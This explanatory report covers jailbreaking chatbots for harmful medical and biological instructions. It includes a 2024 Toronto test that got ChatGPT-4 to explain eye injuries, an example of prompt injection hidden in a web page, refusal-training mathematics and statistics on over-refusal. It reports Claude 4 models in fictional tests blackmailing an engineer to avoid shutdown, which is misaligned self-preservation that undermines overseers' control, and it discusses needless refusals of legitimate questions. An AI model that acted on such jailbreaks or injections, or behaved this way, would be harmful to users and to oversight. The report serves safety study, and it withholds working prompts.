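# Jailbreaking chatbots for dangerous medical and biological instructions, and the limits of safeguards

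## What a jailbreak is, and which medical and biological answers are meant to be blocked

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to decline requests for instructions that could injure or kill, and they add further checks to catch what the training misses. Medicine and biology are among the hardest subjects for these safeguards because much of the knowledge used to protect patients can also be used to hurt them.

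Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behaviour by their models, such as giving users instructions for crimes. They cite a crowdsourced exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. This report gives no working method for getting past a safeguard and leaves out the dangerous content of the answers that testers obtained.

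### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot uses a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. When a user sends a message, the program breaks the conversation into tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many recent models produce intermediate reasoning in the same way before they start the reply.

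Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This gives the model broad knowledge of what the text contained, including material its developers might not choose to teach it. *Jailbreaking large language models*, a 2024 report by the Italian paediatricians Mondillo, Colosimo and colleagues, points out that the text can include unreviewed therapies and dangerous uses of drugs, and that its volume makes it hard to clean. In the second stage, post-training, people write or rate sample answers, and developers adjust the weights further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

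Refusals come from post-training, which makes replies such as "I can't help with that" likely after certain requests. The model has no list of banned topics, and it produces a refusal through the same calculation as any other reply.

The model is also only one part of the product a person uses. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software for processing content. Another component can block a dangerous answer after the model produces it, so testing the model alone and testing the finished product can give different results.

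### What a developer can put in the way

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline harmful requests. Developers commonly add known jailbreaks to the training examples so that the model learns to decline those too, a practice Bengio and colleagues describe as almost universal among the most advanced models. The training makes a forbidden answer less likely, but it does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge.

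Filters act on the conversation. In *Safeguarding large language models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) use "guardrail" to mean an algorithm that takes a model's input and output and decides whether to intervene, for instance by blocking a reply or replacing it with a warning. The classifier that scores the text may be a separate program or part of the model. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, is a language model that sorts messages into categories chosen by whoever runs it. Dong and colleagues note that its classifications are not guaranteed to be correct, since they depend on how well a second fallible model interprets those categories.

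Account checks apply to the user. A company can look for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. It can also reserve sensitive capabilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, a policy called trusted access. Enforcement can shut out researchers who probe a system to make it safer.

Defence-in-depth combines independent safeguards, so an input that gets past one still has to pass the others. This depends on the developer running the system. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without the developer's filters or account checks. They can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

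### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The word "jailbreak" comes from consumer electronics, where owners jailbreak a device to install software that its maker does not allow. Unlike a jailbroken phone, which stays altered, a jailbroken chatbot keeps the same weights, and a new conversation starts afresh.

Definitions of a jailbreak differ slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it by purpose, as an attack by a system's main user intended to get round restrictions on the model's output. Under a definition based on the result, an attempt that ends in a refusal is not a jailbreak. Under either definition, an answer that is merely wrong does not qualify, nor does an alarming answer to a question that the developer never meant the model to refuse. The same answer may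 therefore count as a jailbreak at one company but not at another.

Some jailbreaks work for only one question, so the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. The difference matters most for weapons, since a person trying to build one would need a long series of answers.

In prompt injection, a third party plants hostile instructions in something the model will read, so that the model misleads or harms its user. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A page the user wants summarised and a command the user wants carried out both arrive as tokens.

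Attacks on chatbots differ in who writes the hostile text and who may be hurt. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to summarise a web page about a new prescription, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it to recommend a worthless supplement. The owner is the attacker and the patient is the victim, who may never see the instruction. If a user instead keeps prompting a chatbot until it explains how to poison a relative, the user wrote the hostile text and the person in danger is outside the conversation. The attacker and the victim can also be the same person, as when someone pushes a chatbot into giving reckless medical advice and then follows it.

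The technical literature uses the terms more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to some attacks by the user, and call attacks by third parties "indirect prompt injection".

### The answers at issue

Help with biological or chemical weapons is the most serious case, because it could contribute to the largest number of deaths. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose models can simplify technical procedures relevant to such weapons and help find errors in laboratory work. In 2025 several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with additional safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models could give such help.

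Injuring a particular person is smaller in scale than an attack with a biological weapon, but it is also easier because it does not require a laboratory or a team. Safeguards designed around weapons research are a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle requests for help with this kind of harm. A 2024 test of ChatGPT examined such requests, focusing on injuries to the eye.

Clinical advice can endanger a patient even when nobody means harm. Mondillo and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT, both since superseded, how to treat bacterial pneumonia in a child, with and without a jailbreak. The medicines and doses in the answers agreed with paediatric guidelines. The doctors still saw a hazard, because parents often cannot tell a bacterial infection from a viral one and might give the wrong medicine to a child whom no physician has examined. A couple of questions cannot show how often this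 happens, but they do show that correct medical advice can be unsafe to act on.

Much dangerous advice involves no jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and they discuss it under ordinary malfunctions, not attacks. More refusals would be a poor remedy, since many of the people asking really need a better answer or a prompt referral to a doctor.

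### Why medicine and biology are hard to police

A nurse, a student preparing for an examination and a poisoner might all ask, "Why is too much of a blood thinner dangerous?" The correct answer is the same for all three, and the leaflet that comes with the medicine outlines it.

Knowledge of this kind is called dual use because it can serve both beneficial work and harm. Declining the question would deny the nurse and the student an answer but barely slow the poisoner, who can read the leaflet. Declining a harmless or legitimate request is called over-refusal, and it becomes more likely as a developer makes any safeguard stricter. Asking users to explain themselves helps little, because a developer who sees only text cannot tell a real profession from an invented one. Account checks are an attempt to verify such claims.

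Biology has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a request to explain the main weaknesses in national plans for biological threats. The answer could educate the public and help officials fix those plans, but it could also inform an attacker.

Another difficulty in medicine is that few people can judge the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a question about whether to prescribe warfarin, a common blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke from the irregular heartbeat, but her kidney disease and falls raise the risk of internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor would need time to check a chatbot's reply. Post-training relies on people rating answers, so the training signal is unreliable when the raters cannot tell good advice from bad.

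### From general knowledge to instructions

Developers cannot reliably tell dangerous users from legitimate ones, so they mostly decide what to block by the content of the answer. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists three goals: empowering users, preventing serious harm to users or others, and keeping the company's licence to operate.

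In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, including any steps towards making or using biological and chemical weapons. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could amplify the risk. Dangerous detail is forbidden even for historical or educational purposes, but the model may still discuss the subject. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the freedom to explore controversial topics as a principle of the policy, and gives detailed instructions for building a bomb as an example of what remains forbidden.

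In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether US rules on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus, and the model should say yes. In another, a user asks how to turn a trace of a pathogen into a larger supply, and the model should refuse outright. Other developers write their own rules and may block different answers.

Most real questions fall between those two. An explanation can move from what a disease is to how it spreads to how laboratories study it, with no clear point at which it becomes instruction. The reader's skill matters too, since an outline that means nothing to a novice may be enough for a trained microbiologist. Some of the most useful help, such as troubleshooting, does not look like a recipe, so a rule written with recipes in mind is hard to apply to it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting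 virology laboratory procedures. Both vaccine researchers and someone making a weapon would need to know why an experiment failed.

The line reflects a concern with uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available sources. A dull technical correction may provide far more uplift than a shocking answer that repeats a page of a textbook. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to text a user already has. Its models are allowed to translate or summarise it, because the added risk is small, but not to supply missing dangerous details or correct harmful instructions.

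Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well two groups perform a task, one with access to a model and the other with, for example, only the internet. Weapons law and the danger of publishing the results limit what they can test, so they often substitute harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria. Counting jailbreaks is much easier than running such a study, but it measures only whether a model gives forbidden answers, which may leave the people who obtain them no more capable than before.

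## The 2024 test of ChatGPT on injuries to the eye

In October 2024, three Toronto eye doctors reported that they had got ChatGPT-4.0, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, to explain ways of damaging people's sight (Balas, Wong and Arshinoff, 2024, *Artificial intelligence, adversarial attacks, and ocular warfare*, *AJO International*). They wrote prompts intended to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, and they report that it gave detailed answers about biological, chemical and physical harm. They considered the safeguards significant, but found that they could get past them "with enough effort".

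Michael Balas is an ophthalmology resident at the University of Toronto who has a background in computer science and works on AI in medicine, according to his T-CAIREM profile. Wong is a retinal surgeon and ophthalmologist-in-chief at St. Michael's Hospital, according to the University of Toronto. Steve Arshinoff is a cataract and refractive surgeon with posts at the University of Toronto and McMaster University, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

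The paper's abstract describes ophthalmology as a case study and gives no other reason for choosing it. The most likely explanation is the researchers' specialty, since an eye doctor can recognise a dangerous answer about the eye more easily than a software engineer can.

Their question was unusual for the field. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 187 studies, found through a November 2024 search, that had measured how language models handled eye-care tasks. Of these, 170 tested a version of ChatGPT. The review sorted the tasks into nine types, including answering medical questions, sitting examinations and making diagnoses, and none was deliberate misuse. This shows where eye doctors had put their effort, though the review left out purely qualitative commentaries, some of which may have discussed misuse.

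Balas and colleagues used the phrase "adversarial attacks" for jailbreaks. In ophthalmology, it had usually meant attacks that mislead the models doctors use to analyse images of the eye, which are the kind *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* surveys.

### What the test can establish

The paper is a viewpoint article, a form in which authors argue a position, and it covers one model. One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but showing how often it fails requires a count of attempts, which the abstract doesn't give. The phrase "with enough effort" could describe success on the third try or the three-hundredth, and in the latter case the safeguard would have stopped nearly everyone who gave up early.

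The abstract also mentions no comparison with a search engine or a textbook, so it does not measure uplift. Ophthalmology textbooks explain how infections, chemicals and accidents destroy sight, because doctors have to treat the damage. Describing ChatGPT's answers as "detailed" does not show whether they went beyond what these textbooks contain.

The abstract does not describe any expert grading for accuracy either, which matters because a chatbot's answer can be detailed but wrong. Balas, Janic and colleagues separately tested the same version of ChatGPT on diseases of the eye socket and face, and found its performance promising but uneven across conditions.

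In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that formal grading can find faults in a chatbot's explanations even when it usually picks the right multiple-choice answer. They gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's question bank, then scored the written answers against a standard rubric for correctness, completeness, bias and potential harm. ChatGPT-4 chose the right option on 99 of 120 multiple-choice questions, against 59 for Gemini, but both models' written answers contained errors, omissions and potentially harmful material.

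Errors of that kind could make a harmful answer useless or injure the person who tried to follow it. A test that recorded only whether the chatbot complied would not show either outcome. The full article may contain the count, the comparison and the grading, which a reader would need before citing the paper as evidence of how often ChatGPT failed or how dangerous its answers were.

### A superseded model and an unrepeated test

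OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so the result is now historical. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test or a reply to it. An exact repeat would be difficult because OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4, and a company can change the filters around a model without telling its users.

Ophthalmology researchers have done little to make such work repeatable. In *How Far Have Large Language Models Advanced in Ophthalmology?*, Kim, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.5% of the 91 studies they reviewed had released their evaluation code.

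The result's age is not reassuring, because a newer model that did answer a forbidden question about the eye might answer it better than GPT-4 could. Abbas, Ong and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models outperform human benchmarks on standardised eye examinations, according to Eyewire's *International study shows large language models now excel on ophthalmology specialty exams*. Developers have also added safeguards since 2024, although later tests have found jailbreaks in newer models on other subjects. The 2024 paper cannot show whether the models' greater ability or the added safeguards have mattered more.

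Eye doctors who write about the dangers of chatbots have mostly focused on other problems. Mohamed Naleer and Mohamed Naleer (2026), in *Large language models in ophthalmology*, call for guardrails against clinical mistakes, such as a letter that gives a patient the wrong treatment threshold. Choi and Yoo (2026), in *The DeepSeek-R1 moment*, worry mainly about prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a referral letter. Neither article cites Balas and colleagues. Both are primarily about protecting patients in a clinic, whereas the 2024 test was about a user who wants to hurt someone.

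### What the authors proposed

Balas and colleagues call for more robust AI systems, enforceable regulation with worldwide legal frameworks, and ethical work that starts before harm occurs.

The call for robustness follows most directly from the test. However, the remedy depends on which safeguard failed, and the abstract does not identify it. Developers would need to add training examples if refusal training had a gap, or improve the filter if it missed the answer.

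The proposal for regulation is harder to assess because the abstract does not specify what a law should require. A law might make companies test their models before release, report failures or pay for injuries. Mohamed Naleer and Mohamed Naleer are more specific about clinical use. They want hospitals to audit a model's answers against clinical standards before adopting it, and a qualified clinician to countersign anything it drafts for a patient. Those rules would catch mistakes in hospitals but would not cover people who use a chatbot at home.

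The authors also warn that someone could deliberately train an unethical AI system, which limits what their other proposals can achieve. Better safeguards at OpenAI would not affect a model that somebody else built without any, and an appeal to ethics is unlikely to persuade its maker. Only law, or control over who can obtain the means to build such a model, could address this risk.

### What the law already bans

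International law already prohibits biological and chemical weapons, as well as one type of weapon designed to blind. The treaties bind governments, which must apply them to people and companies through national law.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It effectively prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling and using biological and toxin weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The convention had 190 member states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Biological weapons and health security threats*). Members can ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach (United Nations conference paper, 2024), but the convention has no inspectorate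 of its own.

Chemical weapons have a longer legal history. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added bans on developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The treaty covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, including chemicals with ordinary industrial uses.

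Under both conventions, whether a dual-use material is allowed depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. An inspector or a court can examine records and premises to establish the purpose, but a chatbot cannot.

The treaty closest to the 2024 paper's subject is the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). It bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions, and forbids members to transfer them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to seeing worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200 feet. The protocol exempts blinding that happens incidentally when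 militaries use lasers legitimately, for instance to measure distances.

In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts that the ICRC proposed to outlaw blinding by any means as a method of warfare, but several governments would accept only a ban limited to lasers. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol therefore has no inspections or sanctions and does not prevent stockpiling, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out. It came into force in July 1998, and an undated United Nations record lists 109 parties.

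None of these treaties mentions software that explains how to injure someone. National criminal law can punish a person who carries out an attack, and often one who prepares it, but it doesn't settle what a company must do to stop its chatbot from helping. Since the weapons themselves are already illegal, the paper's call for enforceable regulation is most useful if it is aimed at the duties of these companies.

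### How much such a paper should print

A paper about a successful jailbreak can include the prompts, the answers, both or neither. The abstract of the 2024 paper names the agents and devices that ChatGPT discussed, but readers do not need these details to understand that the safeguards failed.

Choi and Yoo want researchers to report their prompts and guardrails openly so that others can reproduce and audit the results. Without those details, readers have to trust the researchers' judgement that an answer was harmful, and a company can more easily dismiss the finding.

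Researchers also argue that publication adds little when the material is already public. *IatroBench* (2026), a physician's set of tests for important omissions in medical advice, notes that the clinical content in its scenarios is freely available and that the weakness they exploit was already known. This defence is persuasive for that project because much of the content is guidance that patients need to stay safe. It is weaker for instructions on injuring people, because the selection and order of the facts may be new even when each fact is public, and putting them together can be the hardest part for a novice.

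The history of the laser ban is another argument for openness. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, published their full findings and sent them to every state. At preparatory talks in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright. That May, Human Rights Watch published a report detailing American weapons programmes. The report, press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC prompted a high-level review in the US Department of Defense, which announced its support for a ban on 1 September. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

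That campaign succeeded by proving that a danger was real and describing what blindness does to people. It addressed governments, some of which already had the technology, and few private readers could have built a weapon from what they learned. A chatbot's instructions for hurting someone are different because they are written for an individual to follow.

The case for withholding depends on that difference. A working prompt is useful to anyone who copies it until the developer fixes the weakness, and it may keep working on models that nobody updates. A harmful answer remains usable after the fix, because a journal cannot take back what people have already read. The readers the authors most want to persuade, such as lawmakers and hospital managers, would learn almost nothing more from the instructions.

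Withholding everything also creates a problem, because readers cannot tell whether the paper exaggerates. Computer security researchers partly solve this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after it has had time to respond. The abstract does not mention whether Balas and colleagues contacted OpenAI first. Researchers running a similar test could give the full transcripts to the developer and to a few reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. They could then publish the model version, the dates, the number of attempts and the experts' scores, which would let readers judge the strength of the finding without helping anyone cause an injury.

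## How refusal training works and why it leaves gaps

ChatGPT could give the Toronto doctors harmful answers only because its refusal training failed on their prompts. Most of the weaknesses in this training arise because developers train models to refuse late, after they have already learned a great deal of medicine and biology, and because the training works by making some replies more likely than others.

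### From raw text to a refusal

During pre-training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for each next token with the token that follows in the text, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The calculation is the same for a cookery blog and a toxicology chapter, and a model can predict the chapter well only by learning some toxicology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists typical sources of training data: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the data. Some developers also remove dangerous material before training, but they cannot remove most of biology if the model is supposed to help doctors and students.

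After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them. Dong and colleagues divide the next stage into instruction tuning, which teaches the model to carry out tasks, and alignment tuning, which brings its behaviour closer to human values.

Developers usually start by collecting conversations that contain the replies they want and training the model to predict those replies, using the same calculation as in pre-training. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Others pair an alarming but legitimate question with a full answer, because if every example about poisons were a refusal, the model would probably refuse a nurse as well as a poisoner. The model has to infer from both kinds of example which requests to refuse.

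### Training on preferences

Writing a perfect reply is slow. People find it easier to pick the better of two, so in preference training they compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Anthropic recruits crowd workers for these comparisons, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts people's choices. Equal scores mean an even chance, and in the usual formula a gap of three points means that people would choose the higher-scoring answer about 95% of the time. The chatbot then produces answers to a large set of prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

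E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π is the model in training, represented by the probability it gives to each possible answer. The first term is the expected reward, which is the reward model's score, r(x, y), averaged (E) over the training prompts and the model's answers to them.

The second term penalises the model for drifting from π₀, a frozen copy made before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would rarely have given. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI used an objective of this kind in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

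Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that scores well but that no person would prefer. The reward model is also trained and can be wrong, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those that people compared.

Researchers at Anthropic met this problem when they tried to stop models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that selecting training examples by the score of a preference model, Anthropic's equivalent of the reward model described above, worked even worse than selecting them with a language model prompted to act as a judge. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looked like in those situations.

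### Training on a written policy

Examples and comparisons teach a model the developer's rules only indirectly. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model on the rules themselves. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep those that score well. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the chatbot on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them in the prompt. A final round of training rewards answers that the second model judges to comply with the policy.

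Reasoning from rules has a clear advantage over imitating refusals, because a rule can apply to a request that resembles none of the examples. But the model still has to recognise that the rule applies, and it judges this from what the user has written. It also generates its reasoning token by token, as it does its answer, so a misleading conversation can affect both.

A model's written reasoning does not necessarily reveal everything behind its decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies models' internal calculations, partly because reading models' written output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. A developer who sees a model cite the right policy before refusing has some evidence that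 the training worked, but cannot assume that the citation caused the refusal.

### Unlikely answers remain possible

The mathematics of preference training shows why a refusal does not mean that the forbidden answer has gone. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The trained model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A very low reward makes the factor tiny, but no finite reward makes it zero, so any answer the starting model could give remains possible.

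Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request or to answer it. If a refusal scores five points more than an answer and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 148, and the model gives the harmful answer less than 1% of the time. Now suppose another conversation containing the same request makes the starting model 100 times more likely to answer than to refuse. With the same five-point gap, the trained model gives the harmful answer about 40% of the time.

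These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the ideal solution, but they show how a model can almost always refuse in ordinary use but often comply in a context that strongly favours answering. A larger reward for refusing would make refusal more likely in both conversations if the reward model recognised both requests as harmful.

Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. To test automated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Anthropic's ordinary models draw on the same knowledge from pre-training, but later training makes them less likely to use it in certain ways. Retraining an open-weight model can reverse this effect, which would be much harder if refusal training had erased what the model knew.

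### The examples cover a small part of what users can write

The training objective averages only over the prompts that developers include. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible prompts that are 20 tokens long. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list, and a real conversation can run to thousands of tokens. For almost everything users write, developers depend on the model to generalise from its training examples.

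Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt examined how refusal training fails in *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's first Claude models. They proposed that a model's abilities can generalise more widely than its safety training, a problem they called mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a vast range of subjects and styles, while safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. A model may therefore be able to understand and answer requests in a form it has never learned to refuse. They argued that making models larger would not solve this by itself, because a larger model may gain abilities that its safety training does not cover.

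Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of the company's training against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary chats. But the models had also learned to work as agents, using tools such as email. When testers gave them fictional jobs in which they faced being shut down, some blackmailed an engineer to prevent it.

The researchers concluded that the blackmail was mainly caused by a gap in the safety training. They had considered whether something in the training had accidentally encouraged it, but further training of the same general kind reduced the misconduct. Where the safety training gave too little guidance, they suggest, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training and continued the scenario like a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when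 the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character rather than to the model as a whole.

Although blackmail by an agent is different from a chatbot answering a user who wants to hurt someone, the explanation is still relevant to refusals, because developers teach refusals through the same kind of training and with a similarly limited supply of examples.

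### Helpfulness can pull against refusal

Developers reward a chatbot for following users' instructions and also for refusing some requests. Most users have harmless purposes, so complying is the right response far more often than refusing. An input can bring a model's training to follow instructions, or to continue text plausibly, into conflict with its training to refuse, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called competing objectives. Whether the model refuses depends on which training has the stronger effect in that context.

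Rewarding refusals more strongly is an incomplete remedy because it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI has tried to reduce this trade-off by training for "safe completions", in which the model gives the most useful answer it can within the policy instead of choosing between full compliance and a flat refusal. For example, a person who asks about a poison might get an explanation of the symptoms and advice to call an emergency line. OpenAI introduced the approach with GPT-5 in 2025, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations of it for difficult prompts, users under 18 and agents.

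A partial answer can fail because the model doesn't stop at the right point. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail when it framed its reply as harm reduction. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the model's shortfall against its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Many of the replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict. A doctor working with people who use drugs might consider some of them good advice. Even so, they show that an opening refusal doesn't reliably indicate what the rest of the reply contains.

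### The model cannot check who is asking

The reward in the training objective depends only on the prompt and the answer. If a nurse and a poisoner type the same prompt, the model gives both the same range of possible replies. Refusal training cannot teach it to tell them apart, because the difference between them is not in the text. Nor can the model rely on a user's explanation, because it can learn only what a legitimate explanation sounds like, not whether a particular one is true.

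The problem persists in recent models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Its reviewers also saw the model sometimes help before establishing what the user intended, and thought it slightly more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to harmful requests made to look legitimate.

### Which safety training carries over

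Developers cannot train a model on every input, so the value of safety training depends on how far its effects extend beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with the fictional dilemmas that had revealed misbehavior in Claude 4. Each gives the model a goal it can reach by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on the pre-trained models these were built from, because Anthropic had pre-trained both before it published the dilemmas.

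The obvious method, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaves well in a similar dilemma, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this material brought it down to about 1%.

Training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit. The researchers warn that it can hide a problem by removing the symptom testers look for while leaving much of the cause in place. Anthropic had used such training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which had not received this training.

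A less similar set of examples worked better. In these, a user asks the assistant for advice on an ethical dilemma, so the assistant has nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of the more similar dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit. The result depended on the quality of the replies. Claude drafted each one, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to follow. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

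Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution training lasted through later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model's written principles between pre-training and fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents discussed.

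One experiment used material closer to ordinary refusal training, in which most of the users' messages contained a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak. The researchers left those messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. Although the tools were useless for the task, behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster than it did with the plain chats, which suggests that varied context helps training carry over to new situations.

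Direct training can fix a narrow weakness, such as a single known jailbreak, and Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for that purpose. Their results with the dilemmas give less reason to expect it to stop a different kind of jailbreak.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise extra training for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks, and the best methods significantly reduced each kind. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

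However, the title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which matters because the agents could improve their methods by repeatedly checking them against public tests. Developers have no such test for a kind of jailbreak that nobody has recorded.

In December 2026 Lindsey was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, which required carefully made examples and came after more direct methods had produced disappointing results. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has unusually good access to its own models but has studied a limited range of them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that other companies may get different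 results.

### How reliably newer models refuse

A defender of refusal training can reasonably answer that rare failures matter less when models refuse nearly every harmful request. Current models come close to that on straightforward tests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and several other recent models single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and measured the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. It also asked harmless questions on the same subjects to measure over-refusal.

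Anthropic tested each model both on its own, as outside programmers can access it, and through the company's chat service, Claude.ai, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Neither test included the classifiers and other monitoring that Anthropic applies in its products.

| Model | Harmless replies, model alone | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, model alone | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
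|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

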